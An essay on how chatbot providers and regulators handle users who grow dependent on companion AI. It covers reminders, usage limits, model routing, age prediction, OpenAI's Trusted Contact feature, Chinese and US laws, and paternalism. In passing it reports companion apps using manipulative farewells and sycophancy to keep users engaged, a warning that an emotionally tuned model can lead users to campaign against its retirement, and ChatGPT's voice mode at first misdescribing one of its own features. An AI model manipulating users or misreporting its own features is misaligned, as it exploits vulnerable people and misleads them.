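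Reminders might also do harm. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes a February 2026 opinion paper by Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health and media. They argue that a reminder that their only confidant is not a person could deepen the distress of people who are already isolated. It could also lead people to confide more, since a machine won't gossip or judge, and so increase the attachment that reminders are meant to reduce. They also think well-worded and well-timed reminders may help in some contexts. According to MSUToday (2026), they want researchers to find out how reminders affect the growth of dependence and which phrasing works best.

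Their argument is plausible but untested. *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) offers some indirect support. AI-written replies made people feel more heard than human-written ones did. But people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from an AI, so a label can take away some of the comfort. However, these participants read a single reply and had not sought out an AI, whereas a Replika user has known from the first day that the replies come from an AI.

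Until someone runs a trial, the safest approach seems to be choosing carefully when to remind users that they are talking to an AI. Telling them when they sign up or when they ask carries little risk. A pop-up that interrupts someone describing a crisis could feel like a rejection.

### Dashboards and limits

Most phones show how long their owner spends in each app. In 2025 Character.AI began to offer parents a weekly summary of how long their teenager spends on the app and which characters are their favourites. These tools rely on people wanting to lower a high figure when they see it.

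Some people who feel dependent on chatbots don't see any harm from using them. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, the typical dependent young adult gave the lowest possible answer when asked whether chatbots had harmed their relationships and whether they hid how much they used them. The typical participant who was not dependent gave the same answers, so a dashboard with questions only about harm could not have distinguished between the two.

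Personal feedback has had larger effects among heavy gamblers. Jonsson, Hodgins and colleagues (2019), in *Reaching out to big losers*, took customers from the top 0.5% by spending at Norway's state gambling company and randomly assigned them to a phone call about their spending, a letter with similar information, or no contact. Over the next 12 weeks, expected losses (what a player would lose on average, given the stakes and odds) fell by 29% after a call, 15% after a letter and 3% with no contact. The analysis covered only people who received the contact as planned, so it may overstate the effects.

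This gambling study is the closest match to heavy chatbot users, because the company selected people for how much they gambled and told them about their own behaviour. The call worked about twice as well as the letter, which suggests that part of the benefit came from talking to someone. But losing money is plainly harmful and spending hours with a chatbot may not be, so telling a housebound widow that she chatted for 60 hours last month might only embarrass her.

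Optional limits have had mixed results. In *Deposit Limit Prompt in Online Gambling for Reducing Gambling Intensity*, Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring (2019) randomly assigned 4,328 new customers of a gambling site to see one of several prompts to set a deposit limit, or no prompt. More of the prompted customers set a limit, but over the next 90 days they lost about as much money as the unprompted customers. Customers could choose any amount, so many may have set a limit they would never have reached.

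Limits on phone apps did better. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song gave some participants a tool for setting daily limits on their own apps. Their use of the apps that people most often find tempting, mainly social media, fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. If they loosened a limit, the change took effect only the next day, so they couldn't dismiss it in the moment.

Limits that are easy to override do much less. TikTok set a default limit of 60 minutes a day for teenagers, who could enter a passcode to continue. NPR's *TikTok executives know about app's effect on teens, lawsuit documents allege* (2024) reports that in the company's own tests, average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107.

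Even compulsory limits can fail to reduce heavy use. In 2019 China restricted under-18s to 90 minutes of online games on most days. Zendle, Flick and colleagues analysed more than seven billion hours of play and found no fall in heavy gaming (*No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry*, 2023). They could not separate minors from adults, so they could have missed a fall among children. Some children may also have borrowed an adult's account, which would be just as easy with a companion app.

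Cutting back doesn't necessarily make people much happier either. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks. This freed about an hour a day and raised well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, which would move an average person from the 50th to about the 54th percentile. *No More FOMO* (Hunt, Marx and colleagues, 2018) was more encouraging. Its 143 students either used social media as usual or cut down to 10 minutes a day on each of three platforms. After three weeks, those who cut down were less lonely.

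The students who cut down on Instagram could still meet their friends in person. Someone whose only confidant is a chatbot doesn't have that alternative, and might respond to a limit by switching to an app with fewer safeguards. A limit could also take effect in the middle of a crisis. If a provider offers limits at all, it should let people set them in advance, make them hard to cancel on impulse, and keep crisis help available after the time runs out.

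### Routing and age prediction

ChatGPT passes some sensitive conversations to a different model that OpenAI considers better at handling them. The switch lasts for part of the conversation and requires nothing from the user, so it is less intrusive than a time limit. It also avoids redesigning the whole product for its most vulnerable users.

Tests of routing have measured the quality of the replies but not what happens to people afterwards. The main drawback is an abrupt change of voice. When OpenAI introduced routing in September 2025, many users who preferred GPT-4o complained that it had moved them to another model without asking. An attached user could feel a milder form of the loss users felt after the Replika and GPT-5 updates, though telling people about the switch should soften it.

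OpenAI began rolling out age prediction in ChatGPT in January 2026 to determine which users receive the protections for teenagers. The system estimates whether someone is under 18 from signals such as their stated age, how long they have had the account and when they are usually active. Adults wrongly classified as under 18 can prove their age, for instance with a selfie.

The share of adults it misjudges matters more than it may seem. Suppose that 10% of users are under 18, and that the system recognises 90% of them but also wrongly flags 5% of adults. Among 1,000 users,

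minors flagged = 100 × 0.90 = 90

adults flagged = 900 × 0.05 = 45

so a third of the people it treats as teenagers are adults, and ten teenagers still get the adult version. For most of those adults the mistake is a nuisance. An adult who loses a romantic roleplay partner until they send a photograph of their face may take it harder.

Age prediction supports a policy of keeping children away from some products altogether, but even perfect prediction would not help the adults who make up most of the known heavy users. In November 2025, Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chats, after first capping them at two hours a day. Nobody appears to have published a study of how those teenagers fared.

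### Trusted Contact

In May 2026, OpenAI introduced an optional feature that lets an adult name one other adult, such as a friend or relative, as a contact in ChatGPT's settings. That person receives an invitation and has a week to accept it.

If automated systems later detect that the user may be talking about self-harm in a way that raises a serious safety concern, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch first and suggests how to start the conversation. A small team of trained staff then reviews the situation, which OpenAI aims to do within an hour. If they share the concern, the contact gets a short message explaining that self-harm came up in a worrying way, with advice on how to check in but no chat details or transcripts. Either person can end the arrangement at any time.

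The design avoids several problems with reminders. A person reviews each alert, which should catch many of the classifier's mistakes, and the user chooses who receives it. The advance warning gives the user a chance to talk to the contact first, though someone determined to hide a plan might use it to reassure the contact or close the app.

Few people may know that the feature exists. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that, as of September, ChatGPT had never told the health reporter Rhitu Chatterjee, her editor or several other users about it. A colleague who created a new account saw no mention of it either. When she asked the voice version about the feature, it suggested that she was thinking of another app, and described the feature correctly only after she corrected it.

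OpenAI told NPR that Trusted Contact had "good adoption" but gave no figures. It also said the feature did not yet work in voice conversations. This is a serious gap, because Phang and colleagues found that emotional conversations were more common in voice than in text. In text conversations, ChatGPT "may" suggest setting up the feature when a user shows suicidal thoughts and significant distress. That could be too late, because no alert can go out until the contact has accepted.

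Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, told NPR it would be ideal to offer the feature to everyone before an emergency. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside tried it and found the steps simple, but thought they might be harder for someone who was very upset. In focus groups, people who had experienced suicidal thoughts had told her they wanted to choose a contact in advance, while thinking clearly. Prompting people to choose a contact when they open an account would therefore be an easy improvement. The gambling trial suggests that prompts get more people to sign up, though signing up is only the first step.

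Some of the people at greatest risk may still decline to name a contact. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, pointed out that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden to others. A therapist can work through that belief with them and help them decide whom to name, but she doubts a chatbot can. Someone who has lost touch with everyone may also have nobody to name.

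There is some evidence that nominated supporters can help. *Association of the Youth-Nominated Support Team Intervention for Suicidal Adolescents With 11- to 14-Year Mortality Outcomes* (King et al., 2019) followed up 448 teenagers who had been hospitalised for suicidal thoughts or behaviour. In the original trial, researchers had randomly assigned about half to nominate caring adults. Staff taught those adults about the teenager's treatment and phoned them every week for three months. Over the following 11 to 14 years, 2 of the 223 teenagers in that group died, compared with 13 of the 225 who received only the usual care.

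The difference is striking, but it rests on few deaths, and the original trial found little effect on suicide attempts. The supporters also had months of guidance, while a Trusted Contact gets a brief message and a link. The feature covers only self-harm, so it would not alert anyone about a man who has stopped seeing his friends but is in no immediate danger.

### Chinese and American rules

China's Interim Measures for human-like AI services took effect on July 15, 2026. They apply to products that imitate a person's character and offer ongoing emotional interaction. Customer service, work assistants and study tools are exempt if they do not involve such interaction, so an assistant chatbot that many people use for comfort could be either covered or exempt.

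According to a full translation by the law firm City-Yuwa (2026), providers must not induce emotional dependence or addiction by excessively pleasing users, or make replacing human contact a goal of the service. They must let people leave easily and not prolong a conversation when someone asks to stop, which would rule out the manipulative farewells that De Freitas and colleagues found in several companion apps. Where possible, they must announce any planned closure of a service in advance, which gives attached users some time to prepare.

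China's rules require a provider that discovers signs of excessive dependence to show a pop-up or similar notice that the content comes from an AI. The provider must also remind anyone who has used the service for two hours without a break to watch the time. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists both as duties towards users who show signs of dependence, but in the full text of the rules the two-hour reminder does not depend on such signs.

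Laestadius and Campos-Castillo worry about reminders like the first of these, especially for the users who will receive it. China may therefore have made the measure whose effects are least certain compulsory for the people it could harm most. Users flagged by mistake will just find the notice annoying.

In an emergency, providers must offer help and contact the user's guardian or an emergency contact, whom users must name when they register. Requiring a contact solves the enrolment problem that NPR found with Trusted Contact, but users cannot refuse. An earlier draft also required a human to take over any conversation in which someone clearly raised self-harm, but the final text drops this requirement. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*, cite the objection that a stranger suddenly joining a private conversation could make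 things worse.

In the United States, 11 states had passed chatbot laws by June 2026, according to Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Chatbot laws*. They differ mainly in who must receive reminders. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) groups them as follows:

| States | Adults | Minors |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, New York, Rhode Island | Every three hours | Every three hours |
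| Connecticut, Washington | Every three hours | Every hour |
| California, Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon | No regular reminder | Every three hours |

All of these laws also require operators to refer people who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. Most exempt products whose main purpose is not companionship, so it is often unclear whether the laws cover ChatGPT when someone uses it as a friend. Some are not yet in force, including those in Oregon and Washington, which take effect on January 1, 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*.

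New York's companion law took effect in November 2025 and California's SB 243 in January 2026. Under SB 243, operators must tell adults that the chatbot is artificial only if a reasonable person might otherwise be misled. They must send regular reminders to take a break, which also repeat that the chatbot is not human, only to users they know are minors. A 40-year-old in Los Angeles could therefore talk to a companion all weekend without seeing a reminder, while someone the same age in New York should see a notice every three hours.

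Both states went further in 2026, but only for minors. California's SB 1119, named after Adam Raine and supported by OpenAI, will impose time limits and require operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026). GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) adds that public prosecutors can enforce the law and that children or their parents can sue. The California Legislature's *SB 1119*, an analysis of an earlier version, described default time limits that only a parent could change and a 12-hour deadline for alerts.

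New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that it bans 12 categories of unsafe chatbot features for minors, including pretending to be human. Providers must offer more than one way to check a user's age, including at least one that doesn't require a government document, and must delete the age data afterwards.

The next table shows whom the main duties protect.

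| Law | All users | Minors only | Users showing signs of dependence | Users in danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's Interim Measures | AI notice, two-hour time notice, easy exit, ban on inducing dependence | No virtual partners or relatives; a minor mode with optional time limits; parental consent under 14 | Prominent reminder that the content is AI-generated | Help, and a call to a guardian or emergency contact |
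| New York's companion law | AI notice every three hours | None beyond those for all users | None | Crisis referral |
| California's SB 243 | AI notice if a person might be misled | Break and AI reminder every three hours; limits on sexual content | None | Crisis referral |
| California's SB 1119 | None | Time limits and safety plans | None | Alert to a minor's parents |
| New York's 2026 law | None | 12 banned categories of features; age checks | None | None beyond the companion law |

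Of these laws, only China's creates a specific duty towards an adult who seems dependent but is in no immediate danger, and it gives little detail on who counts as vulnerable. In a Sun Yat-sen University journal, Dong and Wang (2026) criticise the Measures for classifying vulnerable people by a single criterion and propose adding mental condition. That would direct help to people whom age limits miss, but providers would have to infer more about their users' health.

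China and California also enforce their rules differently. Chinese regulators can order a provider to suspend its service, but the fine is at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), even when someone's life or health has suffered. California relies more on lawsuits, which can cost a company far more but usually come after the harm. Singer and Sheehan note that neither approach has been tested at scale.

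Comparing states could provide some of the missing evidence. From January 2027, adults in Washington should get reminders that adults in neighbouring Oregon do not, so researchers could compare how long people in the two states use the same app. JCOTS's *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), a study for Virginia's legislature, recommends that lawmakers review the effects of such laws once they are in force. Lawmakers would need usage data from the companies to do this. China's Measures already require providers to include hours of use and users' ages in the safety assessments they send to regulators.

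## When may a chatbot intervene with an adult who has not asked for help?

A provider has the strongest case for intervening when an adult's life is in danger or when there is good reason to doubt that the person is choosing freely. In other cases, it has better reason to ask, explain and offer limits than to impose them. Whether to focus on high-risk users or make the chatbot safer for everyone depends on how concentrated the harm is, which nobody has measured.

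### Soft and hard paternalism

Paternalism means interfering with a person's choices for that person's own good without their consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* explains the difference between soft and hard paternalism with an example from John Stuart Mill. A man is about to walk onto a damaged bridge, and nobody can warn him because he speaks only Japanese. A soft paternalist would hold him back just long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and still wants to cross, the soft paternalist would let him go, even if he means to die, while a hard paternalist would sometimes stop him.

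The philosopher Joel Feinberg defended the soft view. On his account, others may inform someone who is not acting fully voluntarily, or point out a flaw in their reasoning, but must respect a voluntary choice that follows. Arneson's *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* examines Feinberg's claim that the criminal law should not protect people from their own "sufficiently voluntary" choices. Much depends on where "sufficiently" sets the threshold, because people can be more or less free, and any threshold will treat some very similar people very differently. Someone who skips work to talk to a companion after a week of broken sleep is less free than someone who planned a day off for it, but he is not in the position of the man at the bridge.

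Many product measures, such as a break reminder that users can dismiss with one tap, are nudges. They change how choices are presented without forbidding any of them or significantly changing economic incentives. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who popularised the idea, meant nudges to help people reach their own goals. A break reminder does that for someone who wants to chat less, but for a user who is happy with how much they chat, it serves somebody else's goal.

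The same measure can fall on either side of the line, depending on how a provider uses it.

| Measure | Soft paternalism, or none | Hard paternalism |
|---|---|---|
| A question | The chatbot asks whether the person is happy with their use, and accepts the answer | It keeps asking until it gets the answer the company wants |
| A changed tone | The chatbot explains that it will be less romantic, and the person can object | The company makes it colder despite an informed objection |
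| A time limit | The person sets the limit or can dismiss it | The app shuts out an adult who understands the risks and wants to continue |
| A call to a relative | The person agreed to it beforehand, or may be about to die and may not be thinking clearly | The provider tells a competent adult's sister that he talks to a chatbot too much |

Of the four interventions, asking the person a question interferes least, and it is the only one that helps establish whether they are choosing freely. The person can object to a time limit but not to a secret change of tone, even though the change may seem milder. A call to a relative is the hardest to undo, since the relative will still know what the provider said.

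### The protests over GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, restored it for paying users within days, and retired it in February 2026 after about two weeks' notice. Between the restoration and the retirement, OpenAI began routing some messages to other models. This routing is the closest large-scale example of an uninvited intervention with adults.

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that routing applied message by message and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked (quoted in Willison, 2025). Users could not turn routing off. One subscriber quoted in Nield's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* complained of "silent overrides".

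When OpenAI later invited questions about GPT-5.1 on Reddit, users said that the router had reacted to complaints about work, harmless romantic language and fictional violence in *Dungeons & Dragons*. The Decoder reports that some neurodivergent users, who relied on ChatGPT to organise their thoughts, found it harder to use. One accused OpenAI of discriminating against people who were safe and only wanted to vent. These accounts describe how false positives feel to users, but they give no error rate, and members of that forum are more engaged and technically minded than most users.

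*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 posts on X from the time of GPT-4o's first removal. The posts came from only 381 accounts. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o, and about 13% described depending on it for work or other practical purposes. One person compared OpenAI to a "tyrant parent" who says, "No, you don't know what you want. I know what you want!"

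*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) followed the protest until March 2026, collecting 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equivalent (a post could count towards two reasons). Many protesters were therefore objecting to how OpenAI had made the decision as well as to losing the model. Neither study can show how many users agreed with the protesters, or whether the relationships they defended were good for them.

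OpenAI (2026) said it was retiring GPT-4o because newer models had gained the warmth people liked and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure does not show how many others would have chosen it, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying users. According to Semafor, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI also retired the model partly because its potential harms were difficult to limit. If so, OpenAI's announcement left out the reason that attached users would most have wanted to dispute.

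The campaign continued long after the retirement. In October 2026, a supporter proposed that OpenAI release the model's weights, the trained numbers that would let people run it themselves (量子位, *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续*, 2026). Releasing them would completely restore users' choice, but OpenAI could no longer route a suicidal user's messages to a safer model.

### The case for restraint

Making one's own decisions may be part of a good life, not just a means to one. Mill thought a person's own way of living was best "because it is his own mode", even if someone else could design a better one. On this view, a provider that makes a contented user less lonely against his will has still taken a decision away from him. Heavy users often report benefits, and an outsider cannot easily judge from a chat log what those benefits are worth to them.

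Most flags for a rare problem will be wrong, so an intervention mainly reaches people who didn't need it. A question is a minor annoyance to them, but losing a companion chatbot or having a relative learn about it could be humiliating.

People with the fewest alternatives may lose most when a companion is withdrawn. China's rules on companion services, which took effect in July 2026, banned virtual partners only for minors. But at least two major platforms also withdrew companions that adults had created, according to 冷杉RECORD's *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* (2026). One belonged to Cheng Yu, who runs a hotpot restaurant in Shandong and often works until nearly one in the morning. She had never told anyone about the relationship, so nobody around her knew that she had lost it.

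ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026) describes Li Linlin, 24, who had exchanged about 700,000 words with her companion and cried for days. She said it was as if their parents had separated them. Some Chinese companions recreate people who have died, so their users could grieve for the same person twice. Disabled users may also find a companion hard to replace. A11y Paradise summarises a case study of Andrea, an autistic businesswoman who lost her Replika companion to a software update after six months.

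These are individual stories, and withdrawing a whole service is far harsher than asking a question. But they show that adults can lose their companions because of a rule written to protect children, if companies find it easier to remove the feature for everyone.

People may also take their attachment elsewhere. Some Chinese users uploaded their chat histories to other apps, and *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports a similar response in the United States. A provider that intervenes too forcefully may therefore lose any chance to help the person later.

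### The case for acting

Someone who has repeatedly tried and failed to cut down on chatbot use already wants to use it less. Helping that person stop at midnight serves their own goal, so even a soft paternalist can support it. One could also argue for going further on grounds of freedom. Mill would not let people sell themselves into slavery, because that choice would end their freedom to make later ones. Few cases of chatbot use come close to that, but a person who drops every friend for a companion chatbot may find it hard to return to them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) recognises that supportive relationships can strengthen people's autonomy, but that a companion that encourages dependence may weaken it.

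The product may have shaped the choice as well. *INTIMA* (2025), a benchmark of companionship behaviour, includes categories for replies that present the chatbot as better than human company and for replies that encourage the user to keep talking. A person who stays because of such replies has not chosen entirely freely. Unlike the passer-by in Mill's bridge example, the provider created the product and may earn money from its use. It therefore has a duty of care to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm that its product may cause.

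A defender of restraint can accept all this and reply that the company should fix the product instead of intervening with the user. If guilt-tripping farewells keep people talking, the company can remove them without interfering with anyone's liberty. Long hours alone also do not show that a particular person lacks control. Providers have mixed motives too, and a company might describe a change as being for users' own good when it mainly wants to avoid lawsuits or stop maintaining an old model.

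Supporters of intervention see the strength of the protests as partly a sign of the problem. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to campaign against its retirement. Supporters may be right about some protesters, but if every objection counts as a symptom, no adult could ever show that they had chosen freely. Signs such as a lost job or the person's own failed attempts to cut down would be better evidence, because they don't depend on how warmly the person speaks of the chatbot.

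A company influences people even when it leaves them alone, because it has to choose some default personality and some way of ending a conversation. This is a good reason to choose safer defaults, but it does not justify taking away an informed adult's alternatives.

Danger to life is different because a mistake can be irreversible. Many people who have been suicidal would agree, when well, to a brief intervention that gave the crisis time to pass. Soft paternalism also permits a temporary intervention to find out whether someone is choosing freely. When a person is dependent on a chatbot but their life is not in danger, there is usually time to ask them first, so the same argument does not support calling their family.

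### Helping a few people or changing the product for everyone

In *Sick individuals and sick populations* (1985), the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose contrasted two strategies for preventing illness, and the same choice applies to chatbots. A high-risk strategy finds and treats the people most likely to fall ill, while a population strategy lowers the risk for everyone. The population strategy can prevent more illness even if each person gains very little, because a large group at low risk may produce more cases than a small group at high risk. In Rose's data, mothers under 30 were the least likely to have a baby with Down's syndrome, but they had so many babies that they accounted for about half of all cases, compared with 13% for mothers aged 40 or over.

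Suppose a service has 10,000 users, 100 of them at high risk. It could make the chatbot less sycophantic for everyone, which would cut each user's risk by a quarter. Or it could offer intensive help to the 80 of those 100 high-risk users it detects, which would halve their risk. The table compares two ways the same total harm might be distributed.

| | Harm more spread out | Harm more concentrated |
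|---|---|---|
| Harms among 100 high-risk users | 100 × 10% = 10 | 100 × 25% = 25 |
| Harms among 9,900 other users | 9,900 × 0.2% ≈ 20 | 9,900 × 0.05% ≈ 5 |
| Total harms | About 30 | About 30 |
| Prevented by changing the product for everyone | About 7 | About 7 |
| Prevented by helping detected high-risk users | 80 × 10% × 0.5 = 4 | 80 × 25% × 0.5 = 10 |

Changing the product prevents more harm than targeted help in the first case and less in the second. Targeted help prevents 40% of the harm in the high-risk group (0.8 × 0.5), so it prevents more than a product change that reduces risk for everyone by 25% only if that group accounts for more than 62.5% of all harm (0.25 / 0.4). The group's share is about 34% in the first case and 83% in the second. The result also depends on how well each measure works. If the product change cut risk by only 10%, it would prevent about three harms, fewer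 than targeted help in either case.

Targeted help also reaches people who would have been fine. Suppose the detector wrongly flags 1% of the other users, or 99 people. In the first case, the provider would contact 179 people, of whom only about eight would have come to harm without help. That proportion could be acceptable for an offer of support but hardly for a compulsory time limit.

Gambling research suggests that the answer may differ by type of harm. *Prevalence of gambling-related harm provides evidence for the prevention paradox* (2018) examined 72 harms and found that lower-risk gamblers as a group accounted for more cases of most harms, including job loss and the end of a relationship, than problem gamblers did. Some rare and severe harms were exceptions. Delfabbro and King, in *Prevention paradox logic and problem gambling*, raise methodological and conceptual concerns about this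 kind of evidence. If harms from chatbots follow the same pattern, changing the product would better reduce mild dependence, while targeted help might prevent more suicides or delusions.

Rose thought the two strategies were usually compatible, and a chatbot company can follow both. He also thought that removing a harmful exposure, such as smoking, is likely to be safe, but that adding a new protective measure requires evidence of safety. Ending manipulative farewells removes a harmful exposure, while regular reminders that the chatbot is not human are a new measure and would need that evidence.

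A change applied to all users can still hurt a minority of them, as GPT-5's cooler manner did. Providers should therefore start with changes that remove manipulation or false praise, and be more careful about removing warmth.

### Ways to keep consent

**Limits chosen in advance.** A user could decide on Sunday that the app will close at midnight on weekdays, much as some employers let staff commit part of their future pay rises to a pension. If he changes his mind at 11.55 on Tuesday, the provider has to choose between the user's two decisions. It can respect both by making any looser limit take effect the next day, as in one of the phone experiments. This helps only people who want a limit, but it avoids paternalism because they have agreed to it.

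OpenAI later labelled some rerouted replies "Used GPT-5" and gave a brief reason, according to a statement quoted in *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)* (2025), a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. This is much better than switching models silently. A fuller note would include what prompted the switch and let the user correct a mistake, for example by explaining that a despairing message was a line from a play.

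Letting users opt out of a change to their chatbot reduces the harm but doesn't remove it. In an experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, companion users whose chatbot became colder felt less loss if they could return to the original, but they still mourned more than people whose chatbot had not changed. A provider that cannot keep the old version can at least give users notice and time to say goodbye. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that no platform had deliberately designed how such relationships should end. An opt-out makes less sense for a measure that protects someone's life, such as OpenAI's safety summaries.

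A provider could respond more strongly as the possible harm grows more severe and the evidence for it grows stronger, as in this example.

| Possible harm | Weak evidence | Strong evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Less time with friends | Carry on as normal | Ask how the person feels about it |
| Lost sleep, work or relationships | Ask an open question | Explain the concern, and offer a limit or help finding support |
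| Immediate danger to life | Ask directly about suicide and give crisis contacts | Have a trained person review the case, and contact someone who can help, telling the user first if that is safe |

Severity alone should not justify the strongest intervention. A single ambiguous line about death justifies a direct question, because asking is a small intrusion and the answer may clear up the ambiguity, but it doesn't justify calling the user's mother. The chatbot should also return to a milder response when the user gives a good explanation.
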